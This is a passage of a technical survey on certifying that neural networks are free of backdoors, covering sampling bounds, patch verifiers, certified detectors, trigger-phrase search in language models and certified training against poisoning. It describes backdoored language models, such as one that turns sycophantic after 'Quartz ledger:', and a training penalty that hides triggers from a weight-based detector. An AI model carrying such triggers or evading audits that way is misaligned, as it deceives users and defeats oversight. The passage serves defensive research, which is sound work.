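| Is it necessary to stop? | Qwen2-VL | 0.49–0.61 | 0.79–0.90 |

In clear weather, Llava did worse than chance on the yes-or-no question about stopping. Qwen2-VL's figure in the rain is less alarming than it seems. The correct answer about turning was always "yes", so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Chaudhary and colleagues call Qwen2-VL's answers unsafe, but in the failure they print, the model advised against turning because of poor visibility.

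Sampling also has trouble with rare responses. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when a sample contains no harmful response, the Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of harm starts at zero, so it cannot show that the model is unsafe. But a program that finds one harmful response can calculate that response's exact probability by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens.

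*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses this to bound the probability of an acceptable response to a given prompt. Its algorithm resembles branch and bound, with partial responses in place of boxes. At each step, it takes the most probable unfinished response and runs the model once to get the probabilities of all possible next tokens. When a response is complete, a fixed program checks whether it is acceptable. If the acceptable responses found so far have a total probability of 0.65 and the unacceptable ones a total of 0.15, then the probability of an acceptable response must lie between 0.65 and 0.85, with no statistical error.

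Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the model's probability of giving an acceptable response is below 90%. They tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts for each of three tasks, involving leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic language. BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt on the code and toxicity tasks. For Gemma-3-12B, it proved that 281 of the 300 toxicity prompts were risky, while a method that added up the probabilities of randomly sampled responses proved this for only 52. BEAVER left many other prompts undecided. On the code task with Qwen3-4B, it proved 103 prompts risky and 54 safe, and could not decide the other 143.

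The method requires access to token probabilities, and the computation it needs grows quickly with the length of the response. The experiments limited responses to 16 or 32 tokens, far fewer than in a typical chatbot answer.

Wadhwa and colleagues drew the 300 prompts at random from combinations of requests and adversarial instructions so that their results would cover a distribution of prompts. They then applied the Clopper–Pearson method to the number that BEAVER proved risky. For every model, at least 42% of the prompts in the email task are risky, with 95% confidence. They state this figure for all tasks in their introduction, but their detailed results give lower bounds of 27% for insecure code and 14% for toxicity in the best models.

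Chaudhary and colleagues combined Lumos with BEAVER in a similar way and averaged the results of ten tests. For Qwen-3 with 4 billion parameters, the probability of keeping a private email address secret was between 52% and 76% on average. They conclude with 95% confidence that the model has at least a 24% chance of revealing an address. But each of the ten upper limits has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the union bound supports only 75% confidence that all ten are right.

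Sampling one response per prompt instead gave an interval of 0.94 to 0.99. The two results are compatible because BEAVER analyses the model's raw probabilities, while the sampled responses came from the distribution produced by its default settings for choosing tokens. A bound for one setting may be badly wrong for another. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) bounds the error rate of models that judge other models' responses. It states that its certificates hold only if the weights of the model under review, its method of choosing tokens, its system prompt and the distribution of prompts all stay the same after certification.

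## Checking that no trigger of a given size exists

Random sampling can estimate the success rate of one known trigger, but backdoor-freeness is a claim about every trigger in a family, and there are usually far too many to test one by one. Pham and Sun's algorithm therefore has an inner procedure that checks all patches of one size at once on a small batch of images, and an outer procedure that uses many batches to draw a conclusion about the success rate.

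### One patch for a whole batch

The inner procedure takes $K$ images, a patch size and a target label, and looks for a single patch that gives all $K$ images the target label. It goes through the possible positions one by one. For a 3-by-3 patch, it does the following at each position:

1. Replace the nine covered pixels with nine unknowns between 0 and 1. All $K$ images share these unknowns and keep their other pixels.
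2. Bound the network's scores on each image with DeepPoly, a form of abstract interpretation. DeepPoly gives each neuron a linear lower and upper bound in terms of the previous layer, plus a lowest and a highest possible value.
3. Skip to the next position if, on some image, the highest possible score of the target label does not exceed the lowest possible score of another label. No patch at this position can fool that image.
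4. Otherwise, combine the bounds for all $K$ images with the requirement that the target label score highest on each, and pass these constraints to a solver.

If the constraints have no solution at any position, the procedure returns SAFE. This proves that no trigger of the given size exists, because the bounds contain every output the network can produce. If the solver finds a solution, the procedure tries that patch on the real network. If the patch fails, an optimiser adjusts it to reduce the total amount by which the target label falls short. If a patch fools the network on all $K$ images, the procedure returns UNSAFE. If it finds no such patch and at least one position is still undecided, it returns UNKNOWN.

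For example, suppose the patch is a single pixel with value $p$ and the batch has two images. On both images, the highest score among the other labels is 0.6. The target label scores $\max(0, 2p-1)$ on the first image, so the attack works there only if $p > 0.8$. It scores $\max(0, 1-2p)$ on the second, so the attack works there only if $p < 0.2$. Each image can be attacked with some value of $p$, but no single value works for both.

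DeepPoly bounds $\max(0,z)$ from above by the line $(z+1)/2$ when $z$ is between −1 and 1. This loosens the two conditions to $p > 0.6$ and $p < 0.4$. They still contradict each other, so the batch is SAFE. A verifier that checked each image separately would miss this contradiction.

Now suppose the best other label scores only 0.2 on the second image. The true condition becomes $p < 0.4$ and the loosened one $p < 0.8$. The solver can then return $p = 0.7$, which does not fool the real network on either image. The optimiser finds nothing better, so the result is UNKNOWN even though no trigger exists.

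### From batches to a success rate

If a trigger has a success rate of at least $\theta$, it works on all $K$ images in a batch of independently drawn images with probability at least $\theta^K$. The inner procedure cannot return SAFE for a batch if some trigger works on all its images. So if a trigger with a success rate of at least $\theta$ exists, the procedure returns SAFE for a random batch with probability at most $1-\theta^K$. A higher frequency of SAFE batches is evidence that no such trigger exists.

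Pham and Sun apply Wald's sequential test to this frequency. In their worked example, the network is the small digit recogniser with three hidden layers of ten neurons, $K$ is 5 and $\theta$ is 0.9. The two error probabilities and the margin $\delta$ are all 0.01. The threshold is

$$1-\theta^K = 1-0.9^5 \approx 0.4095$$

so the test compares the hypotheses $p_0 = 0.4195$ and $p_1 = 0.3995$. Each SAFE batch multiplies the likelihood ratio by $0.3995/0.4195 \approx 0.952$, and the test accepts $p_0$ once the ratio falls to $0.01/0.99 \approx 0.0101$. That takes 95 SAFE batches in a row, which is exactly the number of rounds that Pham and Sun report for target label 0.

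Any other result multiplies the ratio by about 1.034. The number of rounds for each label therefore reveals how many batches were not SAFE:

| Target label | Rounds | Batches that were not SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 0 |
| 8 | 98 | 2 |
| 3 | 100 | 3 |
| 5 | 117 | 13 |
| 2 | 188 | 55 |

For label 2, 29% of the batches were not SAFE. If a trigger with a 90% success rate existed, that share would be at least 59%, so the test still accepted the hypothesis that no such trigger exists.

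### Six rounds or 95

A direct calculation gives the same assurance for label 0 much sooner. If a trigger with a success rate of at least 90% exists, the probability of six SAFE batches in a row is at most $0.4095^6 \approx 0.47\%$. For five in a row, the bound is 1.15%, which is too high for 99% confidence. A tester who decides in advance to test six batches and finds them all SAFE can therefore reject the existence of such a trigger with 99% confidence.

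The sequential test takes so much longer because its two hypotheses are almost identical. The probability of a SAFE batch is 39.95% under one and 41.95% under the other, so each SAFE batch changes the likelihood ratio by less than 5%. The precision needed to separate 40% from 42% was unnecessary for label 0, where the observed frequency was 100%.

The same effect appears in the other settings Pham and Sun tried. The table covers the case where every batch is SAFE and the error settings stay at 0.01. The times are averages over the example network's ten target labels.

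| $K$ | $\theta$ | Highest chance of SAFE if a trigger exists | Batches, direct calculation | Batches, sequential test | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 41.0% | 6 | 95 | 32 min |
| 10 | 0.9 | 65.1% | 11 | 150 | 47 min |
| 5 | 0.8 | 67.2% | 12 | 155 | 56 min |
| 10 | 0.8 | 89.3% | 41 | 206 | 69 min |

The running times are roughly proportional to the number of batches in the sequential test, although some runs with $\theta = 0.8$ reached the two-hour limit.

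Checking six batches cannot fully replace the test, because a single UNKNOWN makes the check fail. For label 2, where about 71% of batches were SAFE, six SAFE batches in a row would occur only one time in eight. Widening the margin works better. With $p_1 = 0.4095$ and $p_0 = 0.7$, Wald's test accepts after nine SAFE batches in a row and needs about 25 batches for a mixture like that of label 2. The chance of wrongly accepting stays at about 1%, but a network with between 41% and 70% SAFE batches may no longer get a SAFE verdict.

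The wider margin also closes a small gap in the original guarantee. With $p_1 = 0.3995$, the 1% error limit covers only triggers with a success rate of about 90.3% or more.

### "Unknown" for a network without a trigger

The outer procedure returns SAFE, UNSAFE or UNKNOWN. It returns UNSAFE only after it has found a patch and counted the patch's successes on the whole test set, so this verdict involves no statistical inference. It returns UNKNOWN if too few batches are SAFE. This can happen for two reasons even when the network has no trigger with success rate $\theta$.

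One is that DeepPoly's bounds are loose, as in the example with $p = 0.7$. Every batch for which the inner procedure returns UNKNOWN counts against the network.

The verdict can also be UNKNOWN because different patches can fool different batches. Suppose the images fall into three equal groups, and each of three patches works on a different pair of groups. The best success rate is two thirds, so the network is backdoor-free at $\theta = 0.8$. With $K = 2$, every batch has a patch that fools both its images, because two images come from at most two groups. So no batch is SAFE, and the verdict is UNKNOWN however precise the bounds are.

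Larger batches help here. With $K = 5$, about 62% of batches contain images from all three groups and so are SAFE, which is still below the 67% threshold. With $K = 10$, about 95% are SAFE, which exceeds the threshold of 89%, and the test accepts. But larger batches make the solver's task harder and increase the number of rounds. Pham and Sun chose $K$ by experiment and leave a better method to future work. At $\theta = 0.8$, they verified more target labels with $K = 10$ than with $K = 5$ for one sigmoid network, but fewer for a larger ReLU network, where verification ran out of time.

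### Experiments on digit recognisers

Pham and Sun first tested the inner procedure alone on 51 networks trained on clean MNIST digits. Forty-five are small, with three to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons. The other six are three larger fully connected networks and three convolutional ones. For each network and each of the ten target labels, Pham and Sun took the first 100 test images and dropped those that the network misclassified or already assigned the target label. The procedure proved 455 of the 510 network-label pairs SAFE, including every pair for the six larger networks.

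This result is weaker than it may seem from the 89% figure, because SAFE here means only that no 3-by-3 patch fools *all* the remaining images. The verdict can still be SAFE if a patch fools 99 out of 100 of them. For each patch position, finding one image that no patch fools is enough for a proof.

The small networks each took between 14 seconds and just under six hours to check, with the checks for ten target labels running in parallel. The larger ones took between about six minutes and four hours. Networks with tanh activation took about ten times as long as the others, because more of their cases stayed undecided and the procedure had to examine more images at more positions.

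Running the full algorithm on all 51 networks would have taken too much computing power, so Pham and Sun ran it on only six of the small ones. With $K = 5$ and $\theta = 0.9$, the algorithm returned SAFE for every target label on three of them and for nine labels on a fourth. Runs on the larger ReLU network, which has five layers of 50 neurons, took almost six hours on average. Runs on the corresponding tanh network reached the ten-hour limit in every setting.

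The two triggers found in a clean network came from this experiment, in the smaller tanh network at $\theta = 0.8$. At $\theta = 0.9$, the same patches would violate the specification only if they reached that rate, so the choice of threshold can decide whether a clean network counts as having a backdoor.

A third experiment used 45 networks with poisoned training data. The planted white square worked on at least 80% of test images in 33 of them, and the optimiser recovered exactly that square in all 33, taking 50 seconds on average. Pham and Sun made the test easier by keeping only images on which the square fooled the network, which guaranteed that a perfect trigger existed.

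A SAFE verdict applies only to one patch shape, one target label and the population from which the batches came, here the 10,000 MNIST test images. It does not apply to digits from another source. Extending the verdict to all ten labels does not lower the confidence. If a trigger exists for some label, the test for that label must wrongly return SAFE for all ten to return SAFE, and the probability of that is still about 1%.

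### Poisoning as a query for ordinary verifiers

*VPN* (Sun, Usman and colleagues) turns the problem into a series of queries that existing verifiers such as Marabou and nnenum can answer. The user supplies a test set, a patch size and a tolerance, the number of images a trigger may miss. For one image, patch position and target label at a time, the verifier searches for pixel values that give the image the target label. If it finds any, VPN stamps them on every image in the test set. If they miss more images than the tolerance allows, VPN adds a constraint that excludes exactly those values and runs the verifier again.

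VPN counts images to prove that no successful trigger exists. If the tolerance is 10, a successful trigger must work on at least one of any 11 images. Once VPN has found 11 images on which no successful trigger can work, it reports that the network is free of poisoning. The counting involves no sampling error, but the result applies only to the listed test set.

VPN excludes one set of pixel values at a time, which makes almost no progress because nine pixels with 256 levels each have about $5\times10^{21}$ combinations. If a patch can fool one image but does not work on the others, VPN will usually run until its time limit. The published algorithm then returns "invalid", the same result it returns after proving that no values exist. The outer loop counts both as evidence that no trigger exists, so a slow verifier could lead to a false "poisoning free". A sound version would count only completed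 proofs. In practice, it would need enough images that cannot be fooled by any patch. The shared unknowns of Pham and Sun can also rule out a common patch when each image can be fooled by a patch of its own.

Sun and colleagues evaluated VPN on six poisoned networks, so their results show how well it finds triggers, not whether it can prove that none exist. They set the tolerance so high that a patch counted as a trigger if it worked on a single image. Even so, the patches that VPN found in two small fully connected digit recognisers had success rates of about 95% to 97% on those networks. The same patches had success rates of 40% to 81% on two convolutional networks trained on the same poisoned data, the larger of which had about 746,000 parameters. For a traffic-sign network, the search took about 85 minutes and found a patch that made the network classify just over 30% of images as "turn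 right", well below the success rates that most backdoor specifications forbid.

Sun and colleagues recommend this kind of transfer for networks too large to verify. The user trains a small network on the same data, finds a trigger in it and tries the trigger on the large network. If the trigger works there too, it is a real counterexample. A proof that the small network has no trigger does not transfer in the same way, and Le and Cao's results show how much proven robustness can differ even between networks trained with the same script. Sun and colleagues suggest that mathematical conditions on transferability might address this problem, but they do not derive any.

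### One small change added to every image

Related verifiers handle universal perturbations, where the attacker adds the same small change to every image instead of pasting a patch. *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) computes a lower bound on accuracy under the worst shared change $d$ of at most $\varepsilon$ per pixel. For each image, it derives a linear lower bound $a\cdot d + b$ on the amount by which the correct label beats each other label. An integer program then searches for the $d$ that makes at least one bound negative on as many images as possible. Its integer variables represent only images and labels, so their number does not grow with the network.

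Counting the images gives more information than a yes-or-no answer about a whole batch. The table gives the share of images that provably keep the correct label, averaged over three samples of 100. The middle column comes from a verifier that allows a different perturbation for each image.

| Network and training | $\varepsilon$ | Separate perturbations | One shared perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
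| MNIST, four-layer convolutional, standard | 8/255 | 40.67% | 52.00% |
| Same architecture, adversarial | 32/255 | 54.33% | 67.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-4B, adversarial | 1/255 | 51.00% | 54.67% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-4B, adversarial | 3/255 | 0% | 0% |

Zeng and colleagues also extend the result from a sample to the population. With probability at least $1-\xi$, the true accuracy under every allowed perturbation is at least the certified share in a sample of $n$ images minus a correction $t$, where

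$$(1+4t)\ln(1+4t) - 4t = \frac{4}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\xi}$$

At 90% confidence, the correction is about 11.5 percentage points for 100 images and 3.5 points for 1,000. It only has to cover sampling error for the most damaging perturbation, not for all of the infinitely many possible ones, because the most damaging one is fixed before the sample is drawn.

For a standard four-layer MNIST network at $\varepsilon = 6/255$, the guaranteed accuracy computed from 1,000 images was 84.73%, so at most 15.27% of stamped images can get a wrong label. About nine tenths of the images belong to classes other than the target, so no such perturbation can have a success rate above roughly 17%. This single bound establishes backdoor-freeness for a family of faint additive triggers and all ten target labels.

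The method is of little use against visible patches. A white patch can change a pixel over its full range, so covering it requires $\varepsilon = 255/255$, which lets the attacker replace the entire image. Zeng and colleagues found that certified accuracy did not distinguish clean networks from networks with a BadNets patch. They could detect a faint blended trigger that changed pixels by at most 5/255, because certified accuracy fell much earlier as $\varepsilon$ grew than it did on a clean network.

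*Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* presents RACoon, which improves the linear bounds by choosing them jointly for several images. Suppose the correct label's lead is at least $0.05 + d$ on one image and at least $0.05 - d$ on another, with $d$ between −0.1 and 0.1. Either bound can drop to −0.05, but the average of the two leads is always at least 0.05, so no single $d$ can fool both images. RACoon adjusts the slopes of its bounds to make such weighted averages as large as possible. Compared with the method of Zeng and colleagues, it raised the provable accuracy by up to 16.5 percentage points on batches of 20 MNIST images and up to 22 points on batches of 10 CIFAR-10 images. RACoon does not scale to networks trained on ImageNet.

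Later work splits undecided problems into smaller ones. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* that a tool called RABBit does this for universal perturbations by considering separately the cases where a neuron's input is positive or negative. Their own tool, SABRE, splits on the difference between a neuron's values in two runs. They tested it for global robustness on 817 problems, with networks for aircraft, digits, small photographs and traffic signs, so applying it to a shared patch would require a new specification and new experiments. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* instead trains networks so that proofs about shared perturbations succeed more often.

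### Certified detectors

A certified backdoor detector guarantees an alarm for every attack that meets a stated condition. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) presented the first one. The detector takes one correctly classified image from each class, makes 1,024 copies of each with random Gaussian noise added, and records how often the network returns each label. It averages each label's frequency over the images and keeps the largest average. With ten classes, this number is always at least 0.1, and in clean networks that read house numbers it averaged about 0.44. In a network with a backdoor, noisy versions of ordinary images often get the target label, which raises this number. The detector raises an alarm if the number is unusually high compared with those of 50 to 100 clean networks that the user trains.

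The guarantee uses the mathematics of randomized smoothing. Let $\pi$ be the lowest probability, over the sampled images, that a stamped image still gets the target label under noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $\Delta$ be the largest Euclidean distance between an image and its stamped version, and $s$ the alarm threshold. The detector is certain to raise an alarm if

$$\Delta < \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(\pi) - \Phi^{-1}(s)\right)$$

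With $\sigma = 0.5$, $\pi = 0.95$ and $s = 0.6$, the guarantee covers triggers that move an image by less than about 0.70. Under this condition, stronger attacks are easier to detect because their triggers are more reliable.

The theorem also implies that if the detector flags nothing, no trigger meets this condition on the sampled images, barring errors in estimating the frequencies. This guarantee does not exclude a trigger that fails on one of those images or that noise easily disrupts. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that their detector misses WaNet's subtle warps for this reason, although they show that averaging predictions over noisy copies disables many of those attacks.

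For random additive triggers with $\Delta$ up to 0.75, the guarantee covered 98% of attacks on traffic signs, 84% on house numbers, 98% on CIFAR-10 and 40% on TinyImageNet, a dataset with more classes. BadNets squares change an image more, so the guarantee covered at most 15%, 65% and 25% of them on the first three datasets. In practice, the detector found 90%, 95% and 75% of them, but with those settings it also raised false alarms on a quarter of the clean CIFAR-10 networks.

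*RPP* offers a guarantee for individual samples rather than whole networks. Its detector wrongly flags clean samples as poisoned at a rate of at most a chosen level plus $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of calibration samples. This bound does not show that the network has no trigger.

Methods with proofs still reach much smaller networks than methods without them.

| Method | What a favourable result rules out | Largest network tested |
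|---|---|---|
| Pham and Sun, one batch | one patch that fools every image in the batch | three layers of 1,024 neurons, MNIST |
| Pham and Sun, full test | one patch with success rate $\theta$, with a small chance of error | five layers of 50 neurons, MNIST |
| Zeng and colleagues | faint shared changes that lower accuracy below a bound | ResNet-4B, CIFAR-10 |
| Xiang and colleagues | small, noise-resistant triggers on the sampled images | ResNet-34, TinyImageNet |

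By contrast, *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector on more than 5,000 networks with backdoors, including vision transformers. The detector checks the final layer for abnormal weights, which takes about a millisecond per network. It found 97.17% of the backdoors, with a false-alarm rate of 0.95%. This makes it useful for screening a large collection of networks, but passing the check does not prove that a network has no backdoor. An attacker who knows which weights the detector examines may be able to keep them normal.

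### Trigger phrases in language models

A trigger for a language model is often a phrase. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a model that normally corrects users who suggest a wrong answer, but agrees with them if the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". That phrase is four tokens long, and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about $6\times10^{18}$ sequences of that length.

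Researchers have made progress in finding trigger phrases. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect. On models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, it detected 36 of 41 backdoors with fixed outputs and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Khilar reports that earlier gradient-based methods in a public competition recovered about 16% of the triggers, no better than sampling random sentences.

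Khilar looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and scores each token in the vocabulary by how strongly the difference acts on it. It then compares each token's score with its scores in several clean fine-tuned models, because all fine-tuning tends to amplify some of the same tokens. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the highest-ranked token was part of the trigger. But when the attacker added a penalty on this score during training, the method recovered none of the triggers, although the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy did not change.

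A search can also end close to a trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a Llama-2 model with a trigger based on the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them activated the backdoor. An auditor would learn what the trigger is about, but testing only these phrases would suggest that the model has no backdoor.

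None of these methods proves that a language model has no trigger, because a failed search does not rule out the phrases it did not try. The bounds that Wadhwa and colleagues compute do not help much either, because each one covers only the phrase in a single prompt.

For very short triggers, testing every candidate could provide statistical evidence that none exists. Suppose an auditor can recognise the bad behaviour and wants to rule out any single token that triggers it at least 90% of the time when placed at the start of a prompt. Two random prompts per token are enough for 99% confidence, because any such trigger would fail on both with probability at most 1%. With a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, that takes 98,304 runs of the model. For four-token phrases, the same test would take about $10^{19}$ runs.

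Image verifiers avoid this kind of enumeration because one set of bounds covers every pixel value between 0 and 1. Tokens, however, are discrete. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and a region that contains the lists for all tokens also contains a vast number of lists that match no token. Bounds over that region would have to cover these extra lists too, so they could fail to rule out a trigger even when no real phrase acts as one.

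## Guarantees that hold for every tampered training set

Each check so far applies only to the finished network it examines. A developer who collects training data from strangers may want a guarantee about the training procedure, namely that the network it produces would give the same answers even if some of those strangers tampered with the data.

### Quantifying over training sets

Write $A(D,x)$ for the label that an input $x$ gets from the network that a procedure $A$ trains on a dataset $D$. Zhang (2024), in *Towards Robust Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Software*, states the property as

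$$\forall \tilde D \in S_r(D),\ \forall \tilde x \in P(x):\ A(\tilde D,\tilde x) = A(D,x)$$

$S_r(D)$ contains every training set that an attacker with poisoning budget $r$ can make from $D$, and $P(x)$ contains every version of $x$ with a trigger within some size limit. If $r=0$, the formula covers only one network and reduces to local robustness. If $P(x)$ contains only $x$ itself, the formula covers attacks that alter the training data but use no trigger. The certified radius is the largest $r$ for which a method can prove the formula. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that get the correct label and have a certified radius of at least the budget.

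A network can be free of triggers even though its training procedure fails this property. Suppose the procedure ignores the images and returns a classifier that always gives the most common label in the training set. No trigger can change that classifier's answers. But if the training set has 51 stop signs and 49 speed-limit signs, an attacker who relabels two stop signs changes the answer to every input.

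Proving the training property for enough test images can establish backdoor-freeness, just as robustness proofs can for a finished network. The result covers every network that could result from a training set within the budget.

These guarantees assume that the attacker can change the training data but not the training program. Someone who buys a network from an untrusted supplier therefore needs a check on the network itself, such as the detector of Xiang and colleagues.

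Developers usually don't have the clean dataset $D$ either, only one that may already contain tampered examples. Zhang proves that they can still use the method, because if the tampered set is within $r$ changes of the clean one, the clean set is also within $r$ changes of the tampered one. A certificate computed from the suspect data therefore proves that clean training data and a clean input would have led to the same label.

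Budgets are hard to compare across papers. Zhang counts insertions and deletions, so modifying one example counts as two changes. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) keeps the size of the training set fixed and sets four limits: how many examples the attacker may change, how far the features of each may move, how far its label may move, and how far the test input may move. A budget of "1% of the training data" can therefore allow arbitrary replacements in one paper and only small alterations in another.

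### Partition and vote

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), a method by Levine and Feizi, limits how many networks a tampered training example can affect. A hash function assigns each training example to one of $n$ parts based only on that example's content, so inserting or deleting one example leaves the other assignments unchanged. The developer trains one network per part, and the networks vote on each input.

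Suppose 250 networks vote 180 to 70 for "stop sign". An insertion or deletion affects one part, so at worst it moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up and reduces the lead by two. The 110-vote lead can therefore become a tie after 55 changes. The certified radius is 55 if ties go to "stop sign" and 54 otherwise. Modifying an example can affect two parts, because the example may move from one to another, so the guarantee covers 27 modified examples in either case.

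Such large leads are uncommon on harder data. With 250 parts, DPA could certify half of CIFAR-10 against just nine insertions or deletions, according to *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024). Nine changes correspond to a lead of about 18 votes and are 0.018% of the 50,000 training images. Each network trains on only 200 images, which limits its accuracy. More parts would spread the tampering more thinly but leave fewer images for each network. There may be little room for improvement, since Zhang cites a conjecture which implies that DPA is asymptotically optimal against attacks without triggers.

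### Adding a robustness check to each vote

DPA does not protect against a trigger on the test input, which could change the votes of all 250 networks. Zhang's method, PECAN, therefore runs an ordinary robustness verifier on every network before counting its vote. If the verifier cannot prove that the network predicts the same label for every input in $P(x)$, PECAN assumes that the attacker controls that vote.

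Let $N_1$ be the number of provably robust votes for the winner, $N_2$ the number for the runner-up and $N_3$ the number of networks without a proof. After $r$ insertions or deletions, the winner still has at least $N_1-r$ votes and the runner-up has at most $N_2+N_3+r$. Apart from ties, the certified radius is therefore

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{N_1-N_2-N_3}{2} \right\rfloor$$

In the vote of 180 to 70, suppose the verifier fails on 30 of the networks that chose "stop sign" and on 10 of the others. Then $N_1=150$, $N_2=60$ and $N_3=40$, and the radius falls from 55 to 25. Each missing proof for a winning vote lowers the radius by one. Missing proofs for the runner-up don't change it, because those votes already counted against the winner.

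Zhang tested PECAN on EMBER, a malware detection dataset with 600,000 training examples. The attacker poisoned 600 of them and then disguised malware by changing up to three of its 2,351 features. PECAN and DPA each split the training examples into 3,000 parts and gave no answer when the certified radius was too small. The table also includes FPA, which splits the features instead of the examples, and a verifier applied to a single network.

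| Defence | Clean files, correct | Clean files, no answer | Disguised malware, correct | Disguised malware, wrong | Disguised malware, no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.37% | – | 32.84% | 67.16% | – |
| Verifier only | 62.04% | 32.27% | 28.87% | 6.64% | 64.49% |
| DPA | 79.06% | 5.20% | 41.89% | 33.91% | 24.20% |
| PECAN | 42.44% | 56.42% | 29.46% | 2.19% | 68.35% |
| FPA | 76.41% | 23.38% | 34.28% | 0.72% | 65.00% |

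To keep its guarantee, PECAN very often gives no answer. Modifying 600 examples counts as 1,200 changes, so the winning label must lead by at least 2,400 votes. With two labels, at least 2,700 of the 3,000 networks must agree and have a robustness proof, although each learned from only 200 files. When Zhang made PECAN answer every time, it classified 89.15% of clean files correctly but got 25.47% of the disguised malware wrong.

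The 2.19% that Zhang calls an attack success rate seems to include every wrong answer, since the three percentages for disguised malware add up to 100. The theorem implies that PECAN would have made the same errors on the undisguised files even after training on clean data.

FPA did better on this task because the trigger always used the same few features. It cannot handle inserted examples, changed labels or triggers that change position. On images with large patches it produced no answer, because each network received only a few pixels.

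### Random noise in the training set

Smoothing, which an earlier section described for test inputs, can also cover the training data. The developer trains many networks, each on a different randomised version of the dataset, and returns the label that wins most often. The guarantee rests on a statistical predicate about the vote: a network trained on a randomised dataset gives the winning label with probability at least $p_1$, and any other label with probability at most $p_2$. If tampering can change the probability of any outcome by at most $\tau$, the winner cannot lose as long as

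$$p_1 - p_2 > 2\tau$$

One way to randomise training is bagging, where each network learns from $k$ examples drawn at random from all $n$, with repeats allowed. If the attacker has changed $m$ examples, a sample contains at least one of them with probability $\tau = 1-(1-m/n)^k$. For 60 changed examples out of 60,000 and samples of 200, $\tau$ is 18.1%, so a lead of 36.3 percentage points is enough to guarantee the prediction, no matter how large the changes are.

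If the attacker may only make small changes, Gaussian noise on each sampled example reduces $\tau$ further. Rose and Oprea derive the formula

$$\tau = \sum_{s=0}^{k} \Pr[s]\left(2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{s\,\varepsilon_f^2+\varepsilon_{te}^2}}{2\sigma}\right)-1\right)$$

Here $\Pr[s]$ is the binomial probability that a sample contains $s$ changed examples, $\varepsilon_f$ and $\varepsilon_{te}$ are the largest Euclidean changes to a training example and to the test input, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. The table applies the formula to the same 60 changed examples, with each permitted change as large as $\sigma$.

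| Randomisation | What the attacker may do | $\tau$ | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagging | replace training examples | 18.1% | 36.3 points |
| Bagging and noise | alter training examples slightly | 7.2% | 14.4 points |
| Bagging and noise | the same, plus a small trigger | 41.0% | 81.9 points |
| Noise only | the same, plus a small trigger | over 99.9% | impossible |

The trigger accounts for most of $\tau$ in the third row because every network receives it in its input, while four out of five networks are trained without any altered examples. Rose and Oprea also use measures that are finer than $\tau$ and allow smaller leads.

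Wang and colleagues (2020) and *RAB* (2020) presented early versions of smoothing against backdoors. RAB adds noise to the whole training set without sampling, as in the last row. The noise therefore has to grow with the square root of the number of altered examples, and Rose and Oprea point out that this would ruin the network's accuracy. BagFlip combines bagging with random flips of pixel values and labels. It suits defense against attackers who may change a few features by any amount.

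BagFlip gives weak guarantees on datasets that tolerate little noise. Zhang could flip 20% of the pixel values in MNIST before ordinary accuracy fell too far, but only 5% of the features in CIFAR-10 and EMBER. PECAN had higher certified accuracy than BagFlip on all three datasets against triggers that change one feature. On MNIST, a version of PECAN with 3,000 parts matched BagFlip's ordinary accuracy and had higher certified accuracy at every budget tested. Training all 3,000 networks took 10.5 hours on one graphics processor.

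Rose and Oprea published the newest results in October 2026, using a version of MNIST with only the digits 1 and 7. The attacker could move each altered training image and the test image by a Euclidean distance of 1, roughly the effect of turning one black pixel white. With 2% of the training images altered, more than 45% of test images still had a correct and certified label. RAB's certified accuracy was trivial once more than 0.5% of the training images were altered. This attacker could not change labels, whereas Gu and colleagues did so when they planted their backdoors. Against an attacker who changes features and labels but uses no trigger, Rose and Oprea could certify some images with up to 3.5% of the training set altered.

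The benefit of noise shrinks quickly as the permitted changes grow. On full MNIST without triggers, adding noise gave much better guarantees than bagging alone when each change was limited to a distance of 1, but almost no advantage when the limit was 2. Bagging alone always had higher ordinary accuracy. Noise on the labels improved the guarantees only on datasets with two classes, since the label is the network's only information about what to learn.

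All these guarantees carry a chance of error because the developer has to estimate the vote probabilities. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 networks for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and set the error probability at 0.1%. If that probability applies to each certificate separately, up to ten of 10,000 certificates could be wrong on average. A joint guarantee for many inputs that use the same networks requires a union bound, and Zhang notes that the developer must retrain the networks after a fixed number of predictions. With PECAN and DPA, developers can reuse the networks indefinitely.

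*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives similar guarantees from privacy research. Differential privacy limits how much one record can affect the distribution of a program's outputs, so it also limits the effect of a poisoned example. Existing methods for adding up privacy losses can therefore combine random training with random noise on the test input.

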